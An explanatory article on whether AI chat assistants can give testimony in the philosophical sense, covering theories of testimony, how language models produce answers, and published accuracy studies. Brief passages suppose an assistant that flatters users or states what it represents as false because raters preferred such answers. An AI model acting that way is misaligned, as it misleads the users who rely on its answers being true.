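# Epistemic reliability of AI chat assistants as sources of testimony

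## How people learn from others' word, and how a chat assistant answers

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case in which one party tells another that something is so, in speech or in writing, not just in court. People know their own date of birth because someone told them, and most of what anyone knows of history, science or yesterday's news came the same way. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. The epistemology of testimony is the study of when a belief taken from someone else's word is justified, and when it amounts to knowledge.

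Chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are conversational products built on large language models, which are programs trained on a vast body of text to produce text. OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In surveys reported in Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier. Of those who had asked it factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. Philosophers developed their theories of testimony for human speakers, so judging how far those theories apply to chat assistants requires some knowledge of both the theories and how the assistants work.

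### Belief, justification and knowledge

Someone who correctly guesses that the pharmacy shuts at six has a true belief but no good reason for thinking it true. If she read the hours on the pharmacy's door, she has such a reason, called a justification. A justified belief can still be false, for example if the sign is out of date. It is natural to think that knowledge is belief that is both true and justified.

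Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives two short counterexamples to the view that a true belief held on good grounds is knowledge. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but Gettier concludes that he clearly did not know it, because what makes it true is the number of coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

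One of Smith's two grounds is testimony from someone who was well placed to know but was wrong. Philosophers still disagree about what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief. Many hold that the extra condition must rule out veritic luck, which is luck in a belief's being true given how it was formed. One well-known proposal is that the belief must be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.

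What a speaker says can also be true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. In both, Fred, whom Wilma has known for years as a reliable speaker, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the good case, Fred knows this. In the bad case, he has made it up, which he has never done before, but Barney happens to have been there anyway. Wilma hears the same words in the same tone and is equally careful both times. Most people who consider the cases say that she knows where Barney was in the good case but not in the bad one.

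Goldberg infers that a hearer's justification depends partly on how the speaker came to speak, but the cases don't require that conclusion. Wilma could be just as justified in the bad case and merely lack knowledge. Robert Audi holds a similar view, on which justification depends only on the hearer but knowledge depends on the speaker as well. A user can therefore be justified in believing an assistant without gaining knowledge from it.

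### What a hearer needs in order to trust

A belief rests on testimony when the hearer relies on the speaker, or on the channel through which the words come, to connect the belief with the facts. Someone's words can also produce beliefs that don't rest on testimony. In *Testimonial Knowledge*, Graham (2016) uses the example of a woman who sings, in a soprano voice, that she has a soprano voice. A listener who believes her because he can hear it is relying on his own ears, not on her testimony.

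Reductionists hold that a hearer is entitled to believe testimony only if the hearer has positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens one's justification, such as the discovery that the speaker has a motive to lie. Reductionism is named for the claim that trust in testimony reduces to other sources: I perceive that you said something, remember that such reports have usually turned out true, and infer that this one is true as well.

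Reductionists usually trace their view to Hume. The global form of the view requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable, and C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992), argued that nobody could gather such evidence. If I check what Alice says by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly, I eventually either return to Alice or need yet another witness. Nobody has time to confirm first-hand a fair sample of what they have heard about medicine or the distant past, either. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, added that testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability. People are nearly always right about which music they like and much less often right about politics.

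Fricker therefore defends a local version, on which the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. This avoids the regress because I can check some claims without relying on testimony, for example by going to see my friend's new puppy. Small children are a problem for this view because they seem to learn from their parents long before they could check their parents' reliability, and Fricker has allowed an exception for the years of development. Another problem is the traveller in a strange city who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the passer-by, yet seems justified in following the directions. Some reductionists reply that the setting provides more evidence than one would think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an empirical objection, which is contested. Psychologists have found that people are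 rather poor at spotting false testimony, so if justification required that skill, few beliefs based on testimony would be justified.

Non-reductionists hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what they are told, without positive reasons, unless they have a defeater, such as a reason to doubt the speaker. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, based this right on human nature. He thought people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Coady is the best-known modern defender. The standing objection is that the view permits gullibility. A reader who comes across an anonymous blog has no particular reason to doubt it but also no reason to believe it. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no defeater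 because she knows nothing about alien diarists, yet it still seems irrational for her to believe the notebook.

Lackey takes a middle position, on which the hearer needs enough reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. The notebook case seems to show that having no doubts is not enough when the source is of an unfamiliar kind. Reid's defence does not help there, because it appeals to what human beings are like.

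### Whether the speaker must know

Philosophers also disagree about what the speaker must know. On the transmission view, testimony passes on knowledge but never creates it. A hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker, or someone further back in the chain, knows it. If the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes the speaker and has no defeater, the hearer comes to know it too. Defenders compare testimony to memory, since a person cannot know something today by remembering it if they did not know it before.

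Lackey challenges the claim that a speaker must know something for others to learn it from her. She describes a creationist teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it faithfully from the textbooks. The pupils seem to learn that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though their teacher does not believe it and so does not know it. A defender of the claim can answer that the textbook writers know it, so the pupils' knowledge still comes from someone who knows. Graham's case rules out this reply. His creationist teacher has mastered the science of fossils without believing it, and on a field trip she finds a fossil which proves that ancient humans lived in the area, something nobody knew before. She tells the class what the fossil shows, because she is conscientious and would not say it unless the evidence supported it, and the children believe her. If the children now know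 that ancient humans lived there, they are the first to know it.

Audi and Fricker reply that the hearers in such cases may be treating the speaker as an instrument, like a thermometer, and drawing on what they already know about how her words match the facts. That would give them knowledge, but it would be first-hand. Graham answers that the children instead take their teacher's word exactly as they would if she believed what she was teaching. This seems right for the cases as he describes them, though it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition that the children know.

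The other half of the transmission view also has a counterexample. A father who knows that his son is well tells his own mother so when he visits her in hospital. He would have said the same if the boy had been gravely ill, to avoid upsetting her. It is hard to credit the grandmother with knowledge, since she would have heard the same words either way.

These cases show that a conscientious speaker can be a good source without believing what they say, and that a father can be a poor source despite his knowledge. They give us reason to look at what controls a speaker's words rather than at what the speaker believes. A chat assistant may have no beliefs at all, so we have to look at the process that produces its answers.

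### How the model comes to produce its words

Developers begin by training a model on text, much of it from the web. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe the procedure for the chatbots of 2023 in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, and its core has not changed. The program receives some text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. It then compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and slightly adjusts its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the weights come to reflect much of what the text was about, because a fact such as Paris being the capital of France helps to predict sentences about France. The procedure does not label which sentences are true, so a falsehood that many pages repeat shapes the weights in the same way as a fact.

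A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on ratings. In the classic form, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers score higher. Much of the rating is now automated, with another model grading answers against written guidelines or a program checking whether a sum is right or code runs. This training pushes the model towards correct results when they are easy to check. Otherwise, it pushes the model towards whatever looks correct to the rater, and a rater who does not know the answer may well prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I am not sure".

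The trained model generates an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

Suppose a carer asks what a certain benefit pays per week. The rate rose last month from £86 to £90, and in the two years before that it was £83 and £81. A model whose training text ends before the rise might, when it generates the figure, give probability 0.6 to 86, 0.3 to 83 and 0.1 to 81. Of a hundred people who ask, about sixty will read £86, thirty £83 and ten £81. Developers can make the most likely answer appear more often by lowering a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities are squared and the split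 becomes roughly 78, 20 and 2, so the answers agree with one another more often, though all of them are still wrong.

### One question by two routes

So far, the model has answered the carer's question from its weights alone, which is one of two possible routes. The most serious problem with this route is outdated information. Heersmink and colleagues note that in 2023 ChatGPT could not browse the web and its training data stopped at January 2022, so its answers could not reflect any later change. Today's models have later cut-off dates, but a rate that changed last month will usually fall after them.

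An answer can be wrong for reasons other than outdated training text. The text may have been wrong when it was written, or may have mentioned the benefit so rarely that the model confuses it with a similar one. The model may also produce a figure that has no source. False or invented statements that a model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. In March 2023, one of Heersmink's group asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted and got 1802, an error that a training cut-off date cannot explain. Google's highlighted result gave 1503.

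The other route is retrieval. The system turns the carer's question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software copies passages from some of them into the text the model works from. The model then writes its reply, often with links. This reply, a search answer, can contain the new rate even though the weights do not. People also get such answers without opening an assistant. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in search engines within a week.

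An answer can go wrong at more points on this route, though each is easier to identify. The system may not search at all, because the question looks like one the model can already answer. If it does search, the query may leave out the country or the year. The search engine may rank a popular advice page from last spring above the government's own notice, and the advice page may still give £86. The model can also misread the right notice. Such notices often print the old and new rates side by side, and if the model takes its figure from the wrong column, the reply will be wrong even though it links to an accurate page.

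A carer who followed the link would catch that last mistake, but it is hard to say how often people do so. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That means about four in ten of those who use chatbots for news say they click through always or often. Such self-reports may well run high, and the figure may not apply to people looking up a benefit.

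In practice, a single reply can mix the routes. The assistant may take the new rate from a page it has just retrieved and the eligibility rules from its weights, where last year's rules are still the most likely continuation, and state both in the same tone. A link after the rate shows the carer where that figure came from. The sentence about eligibility may have no link, or it may be so close to the linked sentence that the carer assumes the page supports both.

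## Whether an assistant's answer counts as testimony

If a clerk at the benefits office typed a reply telling a carer that a benefit pays £86 a week, everyone would call it testimony. Most philosophers of testimony would not call the same reply from an AI assistant testimony, because they hold that only persons can testify. The distinction matters because philosophers use theories of testimony to work out when a hearer may believe without checking and what a speaker owes the hearer, and those theories may not apply where there is no speaker.

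### What a testifier has to be

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three requirements behind the view that only persons testify. A testifier must intend to convey something, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust, not merely rely on. On the usual view, assistants meet none of these requirements.

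The requirement of intention is the easiest to give up. Readers learn about Sylvia Plath from diaries that were published only after her death and that she did not write for them. Jennifer Lackey, who uses this example, therefore allows two ways of testifying. A speaker testifies that something is so if she reasonably intends to convey it by an act of communication, or if others reasonably take the act to convey it. The carer reasonably takes the assistant's sentence to convey that the benefit pays £86, so the sentence seems to count as testimony in the second way. Lackey still excludes it, because she holds that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives.

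*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) takes up a different reason, which Bernard Williams gave in 1973. A person can assert something she doesn't believe without any fault in her thinking. But if a machine's output departs from the internal state that normally produces it, Williams thought, the machine has broken down. It cannot be insincere, so it "asserts" only metaphorically. This argument fits a speedometer better than a chat assistant, which can depart from the plain answer it would otherwise have given, without malfunctioning, when a user asks it to write fiction or play a character.

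The objection from responsibility is harder to set aside. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which anyone who asserts something commits to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. She does not understand what the words commit her to, so she cannot really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot take on such commitments because nobody can hold it responsible. Holding something responsible makes sense only if it could feel remorse, and they ask how anyone would tell whether a thing like a filing cabinet felt any. Their argument does not depend on this point about remorse, only on the premise that machines are not moral agents, which most people in the debate accept. They conclude that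 a machine's statement gives no reason for belief unless some person accepts responsibility for it.

That seems too strong. Tree rings give a forester a reason to believe that a tree is ninety years old, though nobody is responsible for what they show. Brandom's account implies only that a machine cannot give the kind of reason a person gives by taking responsibility for what she says. The carer may still have the same kind of reason as the forester if the assistant's figures are regularly correct.

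Elizabeth Fricker, who also reserves testimony for persons, makes a similar allowance. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) quotes her remarks on automated airport and railway announcements, which she calls "fake testimony". Fricker says that a traveller who finds out no human being is speaking still has her grounds for believing the departure time, because what matters is that the words relay what is known. Someone at the airport knows when the plane leaves, but when an assistant produces last month's rate from its weights, it may not be relaying anyone's present knowledge.

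### Why the thermometer is a poor model

If an assistant is not a testifier, one might class it as an instrument, like a thermometer or a fuel gauge. Ernest Sosa holds that a person who reads 26°C off a thermometer has a justified belief if the thermometer is reliable and she has some basis for assuming so, such as past experience with it or someone's recommendation.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that accounts of this kind deal with signs rather than sentences. If a phone charger has a green light to show that the battery is full, a philosopher of instruments will ask whether the light is reliable and whether the user sees it properly. The analysis leaves out the proposition that the battery is full because the user supplies it herself, whereas an assistant's user takes the proposition from the assistant's sentence.

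An assistant cannot be calibrated on a single scale, as a thermometer can. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its owner knows in advance what each possible reading would mean. If it reads two degrees high today, it will probably read about two degrees high tomorrow. An assistant writes about benefit rates, drug doses and the *Mona Lisa* in the same even prose, and a good record on paintings is weak evidence that it will be right about benefits.

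Sosa would play down the contrast. He regards language as an instrument for learning what other people think, so he counts knowledge from testimony as a form of knowledge from instruments. Freiman and Miller reply that people assert many falsehoods, so if testimony gave knowledge only by being generally reliable, it would give none. They add that no instrument is perfectly accurate either, since even the best atomic clocks drift apart and need correcting against one another.

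Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, answers the point about clocks by noting that people who use instruments interpret the reading and do not simply adopt it. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06, for example, comes to believe that it is about five to two, which is true. Iizuka proposes to classify beliefs from assistants by whether the user interprets the answer in the same way. A user who asks ChatGPT for the 39th US president and believes the answer, "Jimmy Carter", is treating ChatGPT as she would treat a friend. A carer who knows that assistants often lag behind the official rates, and who takes "£86" to mean that the true figure is probably a little higher, is treating the assistant as an instrument. This classification describes what people do rather well and explains why both comparisons have seemed natural, but it leaves open whether users are entitled to take an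 answer at face value.

### Categories in between

Several philosophers have responded by adding a category. Freiman and Miller call the verbal output of machines "quasi-testimony", which lets them say that a device asserts under certain conditions without implying that it is like a person. They list four differences from human testimony: machine assertion is not playful or imaginative; it follows a script and stays within the context it was programmed for; machines make different kinds of errors from people, because a small slip in the input can produce a large mistake in the output; and machines have no moral worth. They wrote before ChatGPT, and the first two differences no longer hold for current assistants. Assistants still make mistakes that a human expert would not, such as ChatGPT's dating of the *Mona Lisa* to 1802, and few people credit them with moral worth.

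Freiman's later category, "technology-based belief", covers beliefs whose source is not human, as with an instrument, but whose content comes in natural language, as with testimony. The main argument for the category is that it lets philosophers study what assistants produce without revising the concepts of trust and testimony they use for people. Freiman then developed the idea under the name "AI-testimony". To qualify, an output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must have generated it with no other human directly involved, and the user must experience it much as she would a person's statement. These conditions exclude a defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads. They also exclude a text message from the user's brother that a phone reads aloud, because that is the brother's testimony.

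Freiman defines knowledge by AI-testimony as what a user obtains when those conditions hold and the proposition is true. Suppose an assistant tells most people who ask a certain question that the answer is £86, but by chance tells one carer the correct figure, £90. Her belief is true and meets every condition, but it is true only by luck, as in Gettier's cases. The definition therefore needs a further requirement about how the answer came to be true. Iizuka makes a related complaint that nobody has worked out the conditions under which technology-based belief is justified.

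Others doubt that a halfway category is needed. Álvarez and Espinosa think the term "quasi-testimony" concedes too much to machines, because testimony makes sense only among people who are bound by social norms and lose their reputation by lying. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, finds the term unnecessary because AI can give testimony in the full sense.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, make the most detailed case for a middle position. They begin with three reasons to think that chatbots assert. First, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, since people would not use chatbots as they do if the answers were not informative often enough. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. We worry about a falsehood in a factual answer but not in a short story, which suggests that the factual answer presents something as true.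 Third, like speakers who have asserted something, chatbots will defend a statement against a challenge, give reasons for it, and withdraw it when shown to be wrong.

Williams and Bayne set this against the objections that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and a proper relation to the norms of assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn develop the last objection. They hold that only something others can sanction can make assertions. Sanctioning it requires that others keep track of its credibility, that it is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for it. They illustrate the final condition with a thermometer that has a feedback button and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its reputation in a way, but it does not assert anything, because nothing is at stake for it. Butlin and Viebahn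 think the same is true of chatbots.

One possible compromise is that someone else asserts through the chatbot, as a father makes a request through the eight-year-old he sends to buy flour. But in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, nobody fills the father's role. Another possibility is that users are playing make-believe with the chatbot as a prop, as children do when they use a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this view puts chatbots on a level with pocket calculators.

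Williams and Bayne base their own proposal on child development. When someone asks a toddler what she did that day, she answers "zoo!" She partly understands the word and what her listener knows, and she is somewhat responsive to correction. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of the relevant abilities. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, because either one has promised or one has not. The example of children counts against them, since it is hard to believe that a child first becomes able to assert on a particular day. Still, the toddler's grandparents could not decide whether to believe that she went to the zoo just by classing her as a proto-asserter, and they would want to know how often she gets such things right.

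In the thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues that inventing categories does little to answer the questions people have, such as which of two conflicting assistants to believe. Bell recommends leaving the concept of testimony as it is and modelling assistants as human testifiers. The method comes from Mary Hesse's work on analogy in science. For example, a physicist who models gas molecules as billiard balls knows that both move and collide and that only the balls have colours. She uses the similarities to reason about properties she is less sure of.

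Suppose a patient gets different advice from two assistants. If they were doctors, she might compare their track records and see which of them other doctors agree with. She can compare the assistants' track records in the same way, but agreement among assistants is weaker evidence, since those that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes. The comparison with human testimony is useful here because it makes one check each similarity before relying on it. But using it requires already knowing which features of human testimony justify belief. If a hearer's belief is justified because the speaker takes responsibility, the comparison fails on the most important point, but if it is justified because what the speaker says is reliable, the lack of a responsible speaker may not matter.

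### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

The best-known argument that reliability is what counts uses the example of a creationist teacher. Teaching evolution is part of her job, and she does it well, but she does not believe in it. She rejects all the evidence for it and hides this from her pupils and the other teachers. Her pupils still seem to learn about evolution from her. Jennifer Lackey concludes that we should look at the statements that pass between speaker and hearer rather than the speaker's state of mind. As Iizuka points out, Lackey requires the testimony to be reliable but does not require the testifier to know that it is true.

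This may not apply directly to assistants, because the teacher lacks only one belief. She has countless others, understands the lesson, and has decided to follow the textbook. One can test how much these features matter by removing them. If a substitute with no opinion on evolution teaches the same lesson from the same notes, the pupils still learn. If the substitute is a musician who cannot follow the notes and reads them aloud, pupils who can follow them learn just as much, although it is more natural to say that they are learning from whoever wrote the notes. In both cases the pupils gain knowledge because the words still depend on an accurate text.

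An assistant answering from its weights has no such text in front of it. It would be closer to a teacher who once read thousands of books, good and bad, can no longer tell which said what, and gives whatever answer seems most likely to come next. Her pupils could do well on topics where the books agreed and were right, but they would do badly on recent facts such as last month's benefit rate. Lackey's case extends to assistants insofar as it removes the objection that a source without beliefs cannot pass on knowledge. It gives no reason to think that assistants meet the condition she puts in place of belief, and they may meet it for some kinds of question and not for others.

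### Trusting a person and trusting a parachute

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same teacher. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which a client places in her tax adviser, from object trust, which a skydiver places in a parachute. Both involve reliance, but interpersonal trust requires something more. A client may rely on a slapdash adviser because she knows that his boss audits his work, but that does not mean she trusts him. We feel betrayed when a person we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed when a car will not start.

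Pritchard argues that generative AI, the kind behind chat assistants, is not even a candidate for interpersonal trust. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An informant is worthy of interpersonal trust only if it presents information that it believes to be true.
2. Nothing can believe information that it does not understand.
3. Generative AI does not understand the information it presents.
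4. So generative AI cannot believe what it presents, and is not the kind of thing that could be worthy of interpersonal trust.

He supports the demand for belief with the example of a liar who accidentally says something true. Anyone who discovered the lie would feel betrayed, even though the information was correct. He thinks the creationist teacher's pupils would feel betrayed too, especially one who had given up the religion they were raised in because of her lessons. He says that they can and should rely on what she teaches, but that she is not trustworthy. This is less clear than the example of the liar, because a pupil who trusted her to teach the accepted science faithfully got what he trusted her for. The pupil has a grievance only if he also thought she was sharing her own convictions.

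Belief plausibly requires some understanding, but it cannot require much. Patients believe their doctors about conditions they could not explain, and a person blind from birth has beliefs about red things with only a partial grasp of what red is. Pritchard's conclusion therefore depends on generative AI having no real understanding at all.

He bases this on how the systems work. They learned to mimic human reasoning from a large body of human writing, and mimicking reasoning is not the same as reasoning. He thinks their humanlike replies mislead people into believing they understand, which computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot whose users made that mistake. In his view, a chat assistant is closer to a thermometer than to a liar, because a liar has beliefs to misrepresent. He acknowledges some disagreement about whether the systems understand.

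Some evidence supports the dissenters. Training by imitation does not settle what a system acquires in the process, and Williams and Bayne review studies that looked inside the models. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Marks and Tegmark, working with two models of the LLaMA family, found a pattern in those numbers that differed between true and false statements. Shifting the numbers along that pattern made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting them the other way made the models treat true statements as false. So the models had an internal state that tracked truth and affected what they did, two of the things we expect of a belief. Other researchers have urged caution about such results, and some of them treat belief as a matter of degree. Williams and Bayne conclude that the models' states are at least somewhat like beliefs.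 Bell (2026) still presumes that current systems lack genuine mental states, but notes that some philosophers disagree.

This doesn't show that assistants believe what they tell users, but it makes it hard to flatly deny that they do. Even if they do, that isn't enough to satisfy Pritchard's first premise. Developers train assistants towards answers that raters prefer, and a model might in principle represent a statement as false and still produce it because raters liked similar statements. Such a model would have beliefs but fail to present them, as a liar does, rather than lack beliefs altogether, as a thermometer does.

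### Trustworthiness without a mind

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) offers a quite different account that avoids the dispute about belief. Simion and Kelp hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its function. A heart ought to pump blood and a knife ought to cut, even though neither thinks. An artefact can have a function because its designer intended it, or because things of its type have survived by doing something useful. If the two functions conflict, the second takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours. The system works as designed but is still untrustworthy, because doctors keep using such systems to find tumours.

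Fei Song objected that trust can be betrayed, and that an AI cannot betray anyone. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer with an example of Katherine Hawley's. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he does not owe them to you, so you cannot feel betrayed if he doesn't. Trust therefore adds to reliance an expectation of what someone ought to do, and an AI ought to do some things because of its function. This reply works up to a point, but the "ought" seems weak. A car ought to start, and its owner may be right to complain to the garage if it doesn't, but it would be odd for her to resent the car.

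The account also depends on identifying the function correctly. J. Adam Carter raised the case of YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching and which might do so by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching, which is all their account implies. The same reply causes difficulty with assistants. People keep using them partly because the answers are informative and probably also because they are pleasant to read. An assistant that flatters its users might fulfill the function of pleasing them while failing to inform them. A user deciding whether to believe it has to ask whether it is trustworthy for giving true answers, which is close to asking how reliable it is.

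Pritchard would not accept this as a way to restore trust in assistants. He argues separately that they do not deserve even object trust, because their true answers could too easily have been false.

### Who answers for a false figure, and whether trust comes by default

If a clerk tells a carer that a benefit pays £86 when it pays £90, she can go back to the clerk, who owes her a correction and perhaps an explanation. If an assistant gives her the same wrong figure, many people may have contributed to the error, including the developers, the people who rated the assistant's answers and whoever left an outdated page online. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", in which the people and institutions behind the technology are responsible but it is hard to say which of them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma: either these machines do not speak, or we must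 broaden our notion of responsibility.

Even if the assistant does not testify, someone can still be responsible for its errors, as manufacturers are for faulty thermometers. But a speaker is responsible for each statement, so even one wrong figure needs to be put right. A manufacturer is responsible only for whether the product is good enough, and a product that gives one wrong figure in a hundred may well be. In that case, nobody owes a remedy to the carer who got the wrong figure. Responsibility is clearer if an organisation adopts the answers as its own. Green and Michel discuss a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines in its name, and there the department is the speaker. A benefits office that put an assistant on its website and stood by the answers would also be the speaker, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant does not usually endorse each answer.

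The classification also affects whether a user may trust an assistant by default, without positive reasons, as non-reductionists allow with human speakers. Some of them base this right on the speaker's assurance, in which she vouches for what she says and invites the hearer to depend on her. An assistant that cannot take responsibility cannot vouch for anything, so on this view its user has no such right. On Simion's more permissive view, we may trust someone by default to do what a norm in force requires, unless we have reason for doubt. If functions create norms, as she and Kelp hold, this principle could cover an assistant whose function is to inform. But a norm can be in force and still be widely broken. The risk to a human speaker's reputation gives some reason to expect compliance, but on Butlin and Viebahn's account an assistant faces no such risk.

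For a reductionist, it matters much less whether the answer counts as testimony, because a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a stranger, a thermometer or an assistant. Either way, the carer would need the same evidence about how accurately assistants report current benefit rates.

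## How often assistants are right, and what an accuracy rate tells a user

A source's reliability is the share of its answers that are true within a stated class of questions. A carer who asks an assistant how much a benefit pays would like to know that share before she believes the answer. Researchers have published many accuracy rates, and for 2025 models alone the share of correct answers or claims ranged from under 40% to over 95%. They asked different questions and counted different things as mistakes, so she cannot simply look up how reliable an assistant is.

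### One answer belongs to many classes

Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman describe it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that a nearby tree is a maple. The process that produced his belief counts as sight, as sight in good light, and as recognising a familiar kind of tree. Each of these types of process has its own success rate, so a reliabilist can't judge whether Smith's belief is justified until someone chooses between them.

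Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a principled way to choose the type. If the type is very broad, such as seeing, a careful look at noon and a glimpse at dusk count as equally reliable. If it is so narrow that it covers only this one event, its success rate is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false, which would make every true belief justified. Mark Heller had proposed that context determines the type. His proposal seems to describe correctly how people talk about reliability, and it suits someone with a practical question. A person choosing an assistant for general use wants a rate across many kinds of question, while the carer wants one for questions like hers.

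A large study of news answers shows how much an assistant's measured error rate depends on which faults are counted. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, meaning a fault that "could materially mislead the user", as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) puts it. The figure rises to 81% if minor faults are included and falls to 20% if only significant problems with accuracy are counted.

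The rates also varied by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Each question drew only about 90 answers, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but a 38-point gap is too large for that. Results varied by broadcaster too. DW, the German international broadcaster, found accuracy problems in 29% of the answers to its questions.

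Someone who asked Gemini about the earthquake therefore received an answer that belonged to several of these classes at once. It was also one of Gemini's answers, 76% of which had a significant issue. That figure mostly reflects poor sourcing, which was a significant problem in 72% of Gemini's answers. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of its answers. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. Few users make this request, and it may have added to the sourcing problems.

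### Other tests of news answers

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, tested a wider range of news questions in the spring of 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the error rate was nearly 36% for election questions. Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers also includes answers with a partisan lean or badly chosen sources.

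Forum AI found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. It used AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Judges that disagree with experts in one case in seven can't measure an error rate as low as 9% very precisely, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole gap between 9% and 41%.

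*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher accuracy with plainer questions. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in several languages. When given a list of options, the best systems chose the right one more than 90% of the time, even for events only hours old. When the same systems had to write their own answers, as they usually do for users, their accuracy fell by 11–13%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which describes the same study, adds that accuracy was lower in Hindi and dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Accuracy may therefore be below these averages for a user who is already a little confused about the news.

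### Questions about public services

The closest test to the carer's question is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, and its partners. The researchers used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from the pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. The models answered without searching the web.

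Another model split each answer into single claims and checked them against the official answer. Precision, *P*, is the share of claims that the official answer supports. Recall, *R*, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, capped at 1. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the official answer contains ten facts and nine of the assistant's twelve claims are supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is 0.82, about the average for Gemini 3 Flash. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

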